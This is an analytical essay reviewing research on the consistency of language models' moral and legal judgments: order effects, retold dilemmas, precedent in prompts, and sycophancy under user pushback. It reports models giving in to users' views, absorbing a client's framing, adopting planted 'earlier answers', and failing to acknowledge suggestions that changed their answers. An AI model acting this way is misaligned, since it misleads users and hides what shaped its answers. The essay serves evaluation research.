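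Agreement on verdicts can't establish that a model gives each consideration the right weight either. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and Machidon, 2026) compared the reasons people and models gave on 500 moral questions and found systematic differences, which matching verdicts can hide. A better way to measure weight is to change the strength of one consideration and see when the verdict changes, as DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did with the delivery distance.

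### Three values in a circle

Suppose a reasoner judges that violating value A is worse than violating B, violating B is worse than violating C, and violating C is worse than violating A. These judgments form a cycle, so no set of numbers can represent how much the three values matter. A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. A ranking without such cycles is called transitive.

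The circle causes trouble when all three values conflict, because the verdict then depends on which pair the reasoner compares first. A reasoner who starts with A and B finds A worse, then compares A with C and finds C the worst of the three. Starting with B and C makes A the worst, and starting with C and A makes B the worst. Treating the three judgments as precedents leads to the same problem, because no single ranking is consistent with all of them.

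But a circle among values is not always a mistake. Someone might put honesty above loyalty by reporting a colleague who faked a safety test, loyalty above kindness by keeping a friend's secret even though revealing it would comfort someone else, and kindness above honesty by telling a dying man a comforting lie. These judgments form a circle, yet each may be right because the stakes differ from case to case.

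Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models between January and April 2026 for circular judgments, such as judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. They wrote one sentence describing a violation of each of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. In one sentence, a boy set traps for stray cats, and in another, a professor gave a bad grade out of dislike. Each model was given two sentences at a time and chose the worse act, until it had compared all 21 pairs. The researchers did this with six sets of sentences of decreasing severity and presented every pair in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

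They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, and applied three standards:

| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with at least 50% probability on the favoured answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with at least 90% probability on the favoured answer in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

Under the mixture standard, a model that always judges A worse than B and B worse than C must also always judge A worse than C, because every ranking in the mixture puts A above C. This makes the standard more demanding than it sounds. GPT-5.2 did best on the single-ranking standards, meeting the 50% standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% standard in six.

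Wasson and colleagues emphasise how weak and unstable the rankings were. Still, a model that chose at random within each pair would produce a transitive ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so 36 transitive rankings out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Some of that transitivity could come from positional bias. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first act would produce a perfectly transitive ranking, which would reverse when the researchers reversed the pairs.

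Something close to this happened with Grok 4.1 Fast. In one set, deliberately running over a squirrel went from the worst of seven acts to the second least bad when the order changed. Across all five models, reversing the order changed the ranking, or the circular judgments that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. That figure includes small changes, such as two nearly equal acts trading places. In eight of the 30, the reversal changed whether the model met the 50% standard.

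Averaging each model's choices over all 12 sets hid much of this. Four of the five models then had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, this averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from their separate sets. Averaging over the two orders is a reasonable way to cancel positional bias, but averaging over different acts as well can create a ranking the model never used.

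A ranking that changes between sets can be defended on the grounds that the stakes differ from case to case, because the acts change too. This defence is harder to use within a set, where each principle has one fixed sentence, but it is still possible. For example, comparing the cat traps with a boy mocking an amputee raises the question of whether people matter more than animals, while comparing the mockery with an unfair grade does not. The defence does not apply to a reversal caused by order alone.

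All five models answered with a single number and no reasoning, because the researchers needed the probability of the first word. The experiment shows how these models choose between values without reasoning first, but not whether they would still choose in circles if they could compare their answers before committing to them.

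## How order, wording and viewpoint change moral verdicts

Grok 4.1 Fast judged the same act, running over a squirrel, far more harshly in one order than in the other. Other changes to a moral prompt are more plausibly relevant to the verdict. The table shows four things researchers have varied, using the example of Priya, who broke her promise after meeting an old friend on the way.

| What changes | Example | Could a good reasoner's verdict change? |
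|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | "Excuse or blame her?" becomes "Blame or excuse her?" | No |
| How the story is told | Priya tells it herself, or a stranger does | Sometimes |
| Order of reasons and verdict | The model explains itself before deciding instead of afterwards | Yes, if thinking turns up something it had missed |
| Order of cases | Tom's broken promise comes before Maya's instead of after it | No, if the model sees both |

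### Reversing the options

Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models 1,730 short dilemmas written by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife, and must either urge him to confess or keep his secret. Two prompts asked the model to choose between the actions, with the order swapped in the second prompt. Two more asked whether the first action was better than the second, again with the order swapped.

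| Model | Same choice when the options were reversed | Same choice under all four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 96.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.7% | 77.7% |

Reversing the options therefore changed few answers even in these older models. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are less consistent when the question is reworded than when the options are reversed. The comparison partly guarantees that result, because it tests whether four answers agree across wordings but only two across option orders, and four answers can never all agree more often than two of them do. But the drop in agreement is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Four prompts form three consecutive pairs, so if the answers within each pair had differed only 3.9% of the time, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the options were reversed,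 all four would have agreed at least 88% of the time.

The yes-or-no form of the second question may have added some of the instability. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models favoured inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes". Such a model might deny both that confessing is better than silence and that silence is better than confessing. It might also deny both that Priya's case is like Maya's and that it is different. Labels can matter too, as Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* reports that models sometimes chose differently in self-driving car dilemmas when the options were labelled with letters instead of numbers.

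### What averaging repairs and conceals

Researchers usually deal with positional bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results, which Wasson and colleagues call standard practice. Suppose a model excuses Priya 90% of the time when "excuse" is listed first and 30% when it is listed second, for an average of 60%. If position adds 30 points in one order and subtracts 30 in the other, 60% is the model's leaning without the bias, and a researcher can fairly compare it with another model's.

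A second model that excuses her 60% of the time in either order has the same average. The difference matters to anyone who asks only once, because the first model's answer depends mostly on the order in which that person lists the options. Similarly, a model that always picks the first option averages exactly 50%, as does one that picks each option half the time in either order.

Averaging can also understate a strong leaning. A model might excuse Priya 95% of the time if order had no effect. Putting "excuse" first can raise that rate by at most five points, but putting it second can lower it by 30. The average would then be about 82%.

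Averages over many cases hide even more, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as GPT-5 nano's did on the reversed legal arguments. Reporting the flip rate alongside the average would reveal both problems.

### Everyday dilemmas, retold

The fullest test of retelling comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Four models blamed the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, or asked for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in 11 ways, which fall into three families:

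- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- Viewpoint edits retold the story without the forum's language, either in the first person or in the third person about "the main person".
- Persuasion edits added a line meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Each model judged the original post three times, and its most common verdict served as the baseline. The second column below shows how often the three runs disagreed. The other columns show how often an edit changed the verdict from the baseline.

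| Model | Self-disagreement | Surface | Viewpoint | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% flip rate as ordinary inconsistency because it falls within the 4% to 13% range of self-disagreement. Their reading is plausible for DeepSeek V3, but GPT-4.1's flip rate for surface edits was nearly twice its self-disagreement rate. Self-disagreement is also too high a baseline. A post counts towards it if any of three runs differs, while the flip rate compares a single run with the majority of three, so chance alone should produce fewer flips than the rates in the second column.

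Some of the surface edits were not trivial. One removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts.

Verdicts that blamed nobody changed most often (54.0%), followed by verdicts that blamed both parties (50.6%). Verdicts that blamed the other party changed least often (8.9%). This ranking is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, which don't fit the overall flip rate of 12.4% that the paper reports. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of their baseline verdicts, so the rates for each verdict imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%.

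The 24.3% for viewpoint needs more caution, because the question changed along with the story. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum, asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and explained the forum's own labels. The third-person versions used plain labels such as "Main_At_Fault", with shorter definitions. The figure therefore measures the combined effect of a new narrator, a new question and new labels. Asking the plain question about the original posts would have separated these effects, but the study did not test this.

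### When the narrator matters

Even if changing only the viewpoint changed a model's verdict, that would not always be a mistake. If Maya says that she stopped to help the victim of a road accident, her friends have only her word for it, and she has a motive to invent the accident. If a neutral narrator says that Maya stopped, the accident is established in the story. A court likewise treats a party's testimony differently from an established fact.

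If models made this allowance, third-person retelling should have helped the narrator, because the narrator's version would have become the official one. Instead, viewpoint edits led to fewer verdicts that blamed only the narrator or only the other party, and more that blamed both or neither. Dropping the forum's language may explain this better, since the forum's title prompts readers to look for one culprit.

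Retelling a post can also lose facts. In one example, "my ex" became "their partner", which dropped the fact that the couple had separated. That fact could affect who should keep a gaming chair. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in eight. To make the narrator irrelevant, a researcher could state in every version that both parties accept the facts.

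The persuasion edits raise the same difficulty. In one post, the narrator had tried to steer his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea. Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Self-justification often backfired like this, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points across all posts. Reports that other people had criticised the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

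Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. But some of these edits also removed expressions of regret, such as "I felt bad for blowing up", and the models may have been responding to that. Regret doesn't change whether the outburst was wrong, but it reasonably affects how harshly we judge the person.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

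Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions without changing the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate field where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%, although the researchers also shortened the wording. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the structured prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

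A free-form prompt contained only the story, without instructions. With this prompt, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. Only 35.7% of verdicts matched across this format and the two other alternatives.

The samples differ too much to support the researchers' conclusion that the format of the prompt matters more than any edit to the story. For the format tests, they chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, so GPT-4.1 had blamed the other party in only a quarter of them. In the full collection, such verdicts made up more than half and were by far the most stable. The format tests therefore had a larger share of hard cases, so any change would have flipped more verdicts.

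Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, looked more closely at how models' choices change when they reason before deciding. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can spare only one of two groups. The groups differed in size and in traits such as age or occupation. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models averaged 0.641 when they decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first.

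The models' reasons also differed depending on whether they were written before or after the decision. Samway and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the reasons into consequentialist ones, which concern outcomes, and deontological ones, which concern duties, rights or fairness. They then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share. The difference was 0.230 for explanations written after the decision and 0.052 for reasoning written before it. They write in the abstract that reasoning before a decision tends to favour deontological principles, but on average it was still slightly consequentialist.

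Models saved more people when they talked less about outcomes, partly because of how their reasons were classified. "Every life has equal value" counts as a deontological reason, but it also supports saving five people over one, whatever their occupations. Models that gave this reason more often tended to save the larger group.

Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that decides first relies on associations from training, such as the status of doctors and criminals, and then builds a justification. In an argument from precedent, a model that blames Priya before comparing her with Maya may likewise look for any difference that fits its verdict. Asking for the comparison first removes the pressure to justify a verdict already given, though the model could still settle on one early in its reasoning.

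More reasoning does not make verdicts much steadier. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's structured prompts on 69.2% of posts, compared with 67.8% without it. The rate was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for its counterpart V3. Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there appears to be no published rerun on current models.

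### Philosophers and the case they see first

The effect of case order is the most relevant to the problem of rival precedents, and the best evidence about it comes from studies of people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked professional philosophers and others to judge pairs of cases, including the switch and the footbridge, in different orders. Those who saw the footbridge first tended to condemn pushing the man and then to judge pulling the lever about as bad. Those who saw the switch first tended to accept pulling the lever but still condemned pushing, and only about half of them rated the two acts alike. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

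The order also changed which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. This is a serious problem for extracting principles from judged cases, because two people could judge the same cases in different orders and accept different principles.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same two researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario. This reflection did not reduce the effects, even among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues involved. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

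Someone who condemns pulling the lever in the switch version of the trolley problem, after condemning the push in the footbridge version, may be trying to be consistent by treating the first verdict as a precedent. Courts have to do much the same, and the date of a decision can properly settle which case governs. But the footbridge case has no such authority over the switch case, since it came first only because a researcher chose that order.

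### Earlier cases in a model's prompt

There is much less evidence on models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in moral dilemmas, notes that a bad deed can seem milder to people after a worse one, but also that it did not test how such sequences affect models. None of the model studies described here presents two moral cases, reverses their order and measures the effect on a third.

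The closest experiment concerns refunds and insurance claims. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave recent models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases. In one request, a customer had played a game for three hours, past the two-hour limit for a guaranteed refund, but an update had removed a feature the shop had advertised. The past cases were copies of the request with a few facts changed, which made each one clearly approvable or clearly deniable.

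Changing only the decisions recorded in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. But when the past cases included no decisions, those with approvable facts led to fewer approvals than those with deniable facts, by 26.2 points for DeepSeek and 21.0 for Luna.

The models followed the earlier results, much as a lawyer follows precedent. They may also have distinguished the earlier facts, as a lawyer might, since three hours of play looks worse when three earlier customers played for less than two. For DeepSeek, the second effect could outweigh the first. It approved 55.1% of requests when shown no past cases, but only 44.1% after seeing three approvable cases that were correctly marked "approve".

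If DeepSeek were distinguishing the cases soundly, the approvable cases should have lowered approval mainly for requests that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues tested this on 39 requests, using the consensus of three human annotators as the standard. The facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.6 points on requests the annotators would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. With so few requests, the true effects could differ by more than 20 points in either direction, but DeepSeek was clearly less likely to approve some requests that people would have granted.

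Past decisions also influenced the model more when their facts were closer to those of the request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approval by only nine points. Giving closer cases more weight is broadly how precedent should work, but the model also followed near-copies of the request at hand when their recorded decisions were wrong.

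In these comparisons, either all three past cases had the same decision or none showed a decision, so the models did not have to choose between rival precedents. In another experiment, DeepSeek could see a mix of approvals and denials, but the experiment was designed to measure the harm done by wrongly recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues varied the order of the past cases but did not report its effect. In a separate run, DeepSeek first decided three clear cases itself and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline case 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the result is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

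In an older experiment, Yuan and colleagues either told models which of two moral values mattered more or showed them judged dilemmas that implied it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned its original choice in 83.1% of dilemmas when told the priority outright, but in only 13.6% after one example and at most 44.1% after several. Even these lower figures may overstate the effect of the examples, because the judged dilemmas within a prompt always favoured the action in the same position. A model could therefore have copied the position without inferring which value mattered more.

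Two other studies show that earlier material can influence a later judgment even when it is not a precedent. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, online comments and meals after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted later ones by about five percentage points on average, and by about twice as much on items the model was already unsure about. Only the size of the shift is usable, because the paper's scoring formula implies a shift away from the earlier answers while its text describes a shift towards them. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked models to act as a person deciding, for example, how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Telling the models about that person's unrelated good or bad deeds changed their choices.

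Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item. This would prevent unwanted carry-over between items, but it would also remove any earlier verdict the model was supposed to follow. Wasson and colleagues point out that it is unsettled whether order affects models more than people.

A researcher could test for order effects more directly by asking a model to compare Priya's case with both Maya's and Tom's, putting Maya's first in some runs and Tom's first in others. The model would have the same two precedents each time, so a consistent shift in its verdict over many runs would be an order effect. Showing one copy of the model only Maya's case and another copy only Tom's would not test order, because different precedents could justify different verdicts.

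## Accepting an analogy because the user offers it

Users often have a stake in the analogies they offer, unlike a researcher who asks a model whether Priya's case resembles Maya's or Tom's. Tom compares himself to Maya because he wants his friends to excuse him, and a firm's owner cites the precedent that would let the firm win. A model might accept such a comparison because it is sound, or it might be sycophantic and accept it only because the user wants it to.

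### The owner's precedent

Suppose the owner of the firm in the recipe dispute tells a model that the case is just like precedent A, since both firms guarded their recipes, and asks it to confirm that the firm will win. The analogy is poor. The rival in A had bribed an employee, and the firm in A had not shown its secret to outsiders. The model could reply in four ways:

| Reply | What the model tells the owner |
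|---|---|
| Acceptance | Both firms guarded their secrets, so A governs and your firm should win. |
| Rejection with the relevant difference | A does not settle this, because that rival paid a bribe and your firm showed its recipe to outsiders. |
| Partial acceptance | A helps you on guarding the secret, but it does not show that guarding outweighs the disclosures. |
| Request for missing facts | Did the outsiders promise to keep the recipe confidential, and how did your rival get it? |

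Only acceptance is wrong on these facts, and a good lawyer would probably combine the other three. The questions matter because the answers could repair the analogy. If the owner replies that the outsiders had promised secrecy and that the rival knowingly bought the recipe from one of them, both differences matter much less, and a model that had rejected the comparison should then accept it.

If the owner replies only "I'm sure A applies", nothing about the two cases has changed. The model can reasonably check its work and correct any mistake it finds, but the owner's confidence is almost worthless as evidence, because an owner would want A to apply either way. (An independent specialist's opinion would count for more.)

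A model that accepts a user's poor analogy may be bad at comparing cases rather than sycophantic, and might accept the same analogy from anyone. To establish sycophancy, a researcher has to show that the model accepts the analogy more often when the user wants it to.

### What a flip rate hides

Most sycophancy tests ask a question, push back on the answer and report how often the model changes it. That rate can include changes the pushback didn't cause, as Huang and Zhang (2026) show in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed short conversations with 11 models, each consisting of a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback. They also ran a control version that deleted only the pushback, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback.

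The next table shows how much two kinds of pushback raised the flip rate, in percentage points, on 240 short moral stories. In one, the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently. In the other, the user mildly questioned the answer without proposing another.

| Model | User states the opposite view | User questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
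| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, so a benchmark that used only one kind would rank these models quite differently from a benchmark that used the other.

The average also depends on how many hard questions the test contains. Claude Sonnet 5's figure rose from 25.5 to 91.7 points on the ten stories where its initial answers had been most divided. Ten stories out of 240 contribute less than four points to the average, so this weakness barely shows. Disputes with a respectable precedent on each side should produce many such divided answers, and an average over mostly easy questions will understate the risk there.

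When the conversation included the model's rationale as well as its verdict, the stated opposite view moved the nine models tested only about three points less on average. Filler text that claimed careful thought but contained no argument had much of the same effect. If this holds for analogies, a model that has already explained why A differs from the owner's case may change its answer almost as easily as one that has only said "no".

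The flip rate's worst fault is that it doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. On arithmetic, where the right answer is known, Huang and Zhang found that one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that self-correction outweighed caving once models had room to finish their reasoning. Nine of Huang and Zhang's 11 models answered without visible reasoning, so their figures may overstate how easily those models would give in when using it.

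When a model gives in to a user, the cause is sometimes closer to ignorance than to flattery. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user insist on a wrong answer for three turns. With reasoning switched off, eight models gave in on 35.5% of the hard logic puzzles they could not solve, but on only 3.5% of those they could. At maximum reasoning, the two models tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, never gave in on a puzzle. More reasoning works where a model can check the answer, but personal choices can't be verified in the same way. In conversations about those choices, the eight models ended up endorsing the user's position 77.0% of the time.

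### Distance and numbers

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied what makes a model change its answer to a moral question when shown another view. They tested eight models released between 2024 and 2026 on 78 dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Each model first rated its position on a seven-point scale between two options. They then varied one thing at a time: how far the other view was from the model's own, who supposedly held it, and how many others agreed with it.

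In the study of distance, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and argued for a position one to six points away. The table shows how much of that gap the model closed on average. The threshold, given with a 95% interval, is the distance at which the model's tendency to adopt the exact position changed direction.

| Model | Threshold | Gap closed, 1–2 points away | Gap closed, 4–6 points away |
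|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 (2.2–4.4) | 31% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5 (3.0–4.0) | 4% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 2.3 (2.0–4.7) | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unclear | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5 (3.2–4.9) | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Unclear | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Unclear | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.1 (3.4–4.4) | 46% | 12% |

Wang and Koch compare this to a "latitude of acceptance", the idea from social psychology that people accept views near their own and reject those beyond a certain distance. Models may have learned this pattern from human writing. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for ratings of each argument's persuasiveness and clarity, so weaker arguments for distant positions do not seem to explain it. It largely disappeared on factual questions, although they tested only 17.

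This pattern is partly due to measuring movement as a share of the gap, though. A model that always moved one point would close half of a two-point gap but only a fifth of a five-point gap. Qwen3.7-Max's figures, 50% and 21%, nearly match this, so it may have moved just as far toward distant views as toward close ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, however, moved fewer points when the view was further away.

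Mild initial opinions could explain some of the rest. The opposing positions were at or beyond the neutral midpoint, so a model that started at 7 could never receive one less than three points away. All the one- and two-point tests therefore came from dilemmas on which the model started with no extreme view. Wang and Koch allowed for this in one analysis, but they estimated the thresholds from distance alone.

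They also conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views, but the evidence is weak. Only two of the newer models have a clear threshold, and their intervals overlap those of the older models. DeepSeek V3.2 doesn't fit the general account either, because its threshold marks where its willingness stopped rising.

An analogy's quality doesn't depend on how close its verdict is to the model's own view. A model may therefore accept a poor analogy for a slightly different verdict but reject an excellent one for the opposite verdict. Wang and Koch warn that a model that discounts distant views may be discounting a legitimate correction.

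In the study of group pressure, each model debated three copies of itself that the researchers had told to support or oppose its view. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 became steadily less confident as the number of opponents rose. Five others, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, remained at least as confident as before as long as they had one ally, and three of them were most confident with exactly one. Against three opponents, GPT-5.4's probability of giving its original answer fell by 38 percentage points, about as much as Phi-4's and Qwen2.5's, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini stayed confident. Each opponent also gave an argument, so the models may have been responding to one-sided arguments as well as to the number of opponents.

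### Whose view is it?

In the remaining study, Wang and Koch took a position the model did not prefer and described it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. The table shows how often the model then rated that position more likely than its real preference.

| Model | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
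| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

No model favoured a view attributed to the user over one attributed to itself. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports a similar result. Telling seven models that a counterargument was their own earlier work, rather than showing it anonymously, raised their flip rates by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

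The newer models resisted these claims much better, but not with every kind of prompt. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position 85% of the time when told to "consider" it in its answer. It may have interpreted this as an instruction to adopt the position, so an owner who writes "consider precedent A" could unintentionally get the same result.

Wang and Koch invented the model's earlier answer and used it to draw the model away from its real preference. In the one-sided trials that Suttle and Lillis ran on appeal cases, the earlier verdict was real, and a full legal argument attacked it. Claude models gave up that verdict more readily when the conversation showed that it was their own. Both results could hold despite the apparent conflict, because a model might accept a false claim about what it said before and still fail to defend what it really said.

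Wang and Koch attribute their result to a preference for consistency, but the invented answer was also a claim in the prompt, so a model that tends to accept users' claims would accept it. Their study of distance is closer to the legal study, because it reminded the model of its real answer and then presented arguments against that answer. But every argument came with the reminder, so the study can't show whether the reminder made the model less likely to change its answer.

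Wang and Koch also tested whether the planted views lasted. After a model adopted a view, they gave it one argument for its original preference. Between 26% and 47% of the adopted views survived in seven models, and 86% survived in Qwen2.5. Their discussion calls the adopted views "remarkably durable", although most survived only in Qwen2.5.

### A client's version of events

A legal client's story usually contains an implicit analogy and a theory of who is to blame, and the client rarely asks whether the analogy holds. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models question such stories. Legal experts took 461 Chinese and American court cases and wrote two versions of each important fact, one as the client believed it and one as it appeared in the court record. A model interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo.

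A panel of models graded the work. "Fact Coverage" measures how many of the facts the model collected, and "Fact Resolution" measures how many the memo handled correctly given the court record. The researchers treat high coverage with low resolution as a sign that the model has absorbed the client's framing. "Inquiry" measures whether the model asked the follow-up questions the experts considered necessary, much like asking the recipe firm's owner about confidentiality agreements.

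| Model | Fact Coverage | Fact Resolution | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.576 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.386 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.504 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.399 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.355 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.671 | 0.377 | 0.292 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest on all three measures among the 26 models tested, and no one appears to have published a rerun on later models. Grok 4.1 Fast collected nearly as many facts as GPT-5.5 but handled far fewer of them correctly.

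In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.950 for coverage and 0.100 for resolution. It asked many relevant questions, but it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. Checking each sentence of its memo for invented facts would not have caught this error, because everything in the memo was supported by the interview.

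The gap between the two scores suggests sycophancy but doesn't establish it, since a model may collect a fact and then mishandle it because it doesn't know the law or writes a disorganised memo. The results for different kinds of client also fit poorly with simple capitulation. Clients who challenged the lawyer lowered the scores only a little, while deferential and reluctant clients lowered them more, mainly because the models learned less from them. With one reluctant client, Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the client's case. To isolate sycophancy, the researchers could have the other party to the dispute tell the same story and see whether the model questions it more closely.

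### An advocate who changes sides

Judges face a related problem when an advocate says something that doesn't fit their own case. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models play United States Supreme Court justices so that lawyers could practise against them. In 50 test items, the advocate suddenly conceded a large part of their own argument. We would expect a real justice to challenge this, but the simulated justices, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did so less than 10% of the time.

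That figure probably understates what the models detected. In one published example, a government lawyer in an immigration case starts arguing for wider judicial review. Gemini's reply restates the position the lawyer had taken "until a moment ago" and includes the question "Is that still your position?" The researchers present this as an example of sycophancy, but an alert judge might ask the same question. Qwen3-32B, one of the models being tested, also marked the replies.

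The test also differs from the recipe owner's request in that the advocate gains nothing by conceding. A judge can properly accept a concession, and failing to question one may show inattention more than a wish to please.

### Planting a flawed analogy

The same study comes closest to testing a planted analogy. GPT-4o wrote advocates' answers containing ten kinds of error, one of which was treating two things as equivalent because they were superficially similar. The best simulated justices caught more than 80% of the errors in seven of the ten categories, and they did better when the prompt told them to look for even small logical mistakes. But an advocate always made the error, so the test can't show whether the speaker's identity mattered.

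No published experiment appears to plant a flawed legal or moral analogy and change only who endorses it. The claim that models accept bad analogies to please users rests mainly on related tests, and some of those suggest other causes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) planted plausible but wrong justifications in probability exercises and lowered every model's accuracy, but bad reasoning may mislead a model no matter who supplies it. Molfetta and colleagues used altered statutes with no user's opinion attached. The model that accepted a misstated holding of *Holder* may not have known the case well enough.

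Evidence on the effect of endorsement itself is mixed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that appeals to authority made models more likely to switch answers, whether or not their original answer was right. Yang and colleagues kept the wording of the user's preferred answer the same and added different openings, including appeals to authority and popularity. On average, fallacious openings were no more persuasive than plain repetition. The user in their study had already insisted three times, so an appeal to authority may have had little further effect.

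A direct test could borrow their method of keeping the wording fixed. It would need several controls:

- The same analogy with nobody endorsing it, and again with the opposing party endorsing it, to measure how convincing it is by itself.
- A sound analogy from the same user, to catch a model that rejects whatever users propose.
- The user's preferred result with no analogy, to separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of the user's wishes.
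- Users on both sides of the dispute, so that a model's leaning towards firms or rivals cancels out.
- Repeated runs of each prompt, to measure ordinary inconsistency.
- A later message that adds either a fact that repairs the analogy or only more insistence.

Graders should record which of the four replies the model gave and whether it named the difference that matters. They should not rely on the model's account of what influenced it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that nine of 11 leading models acknowledged a user's suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it changed their answer.

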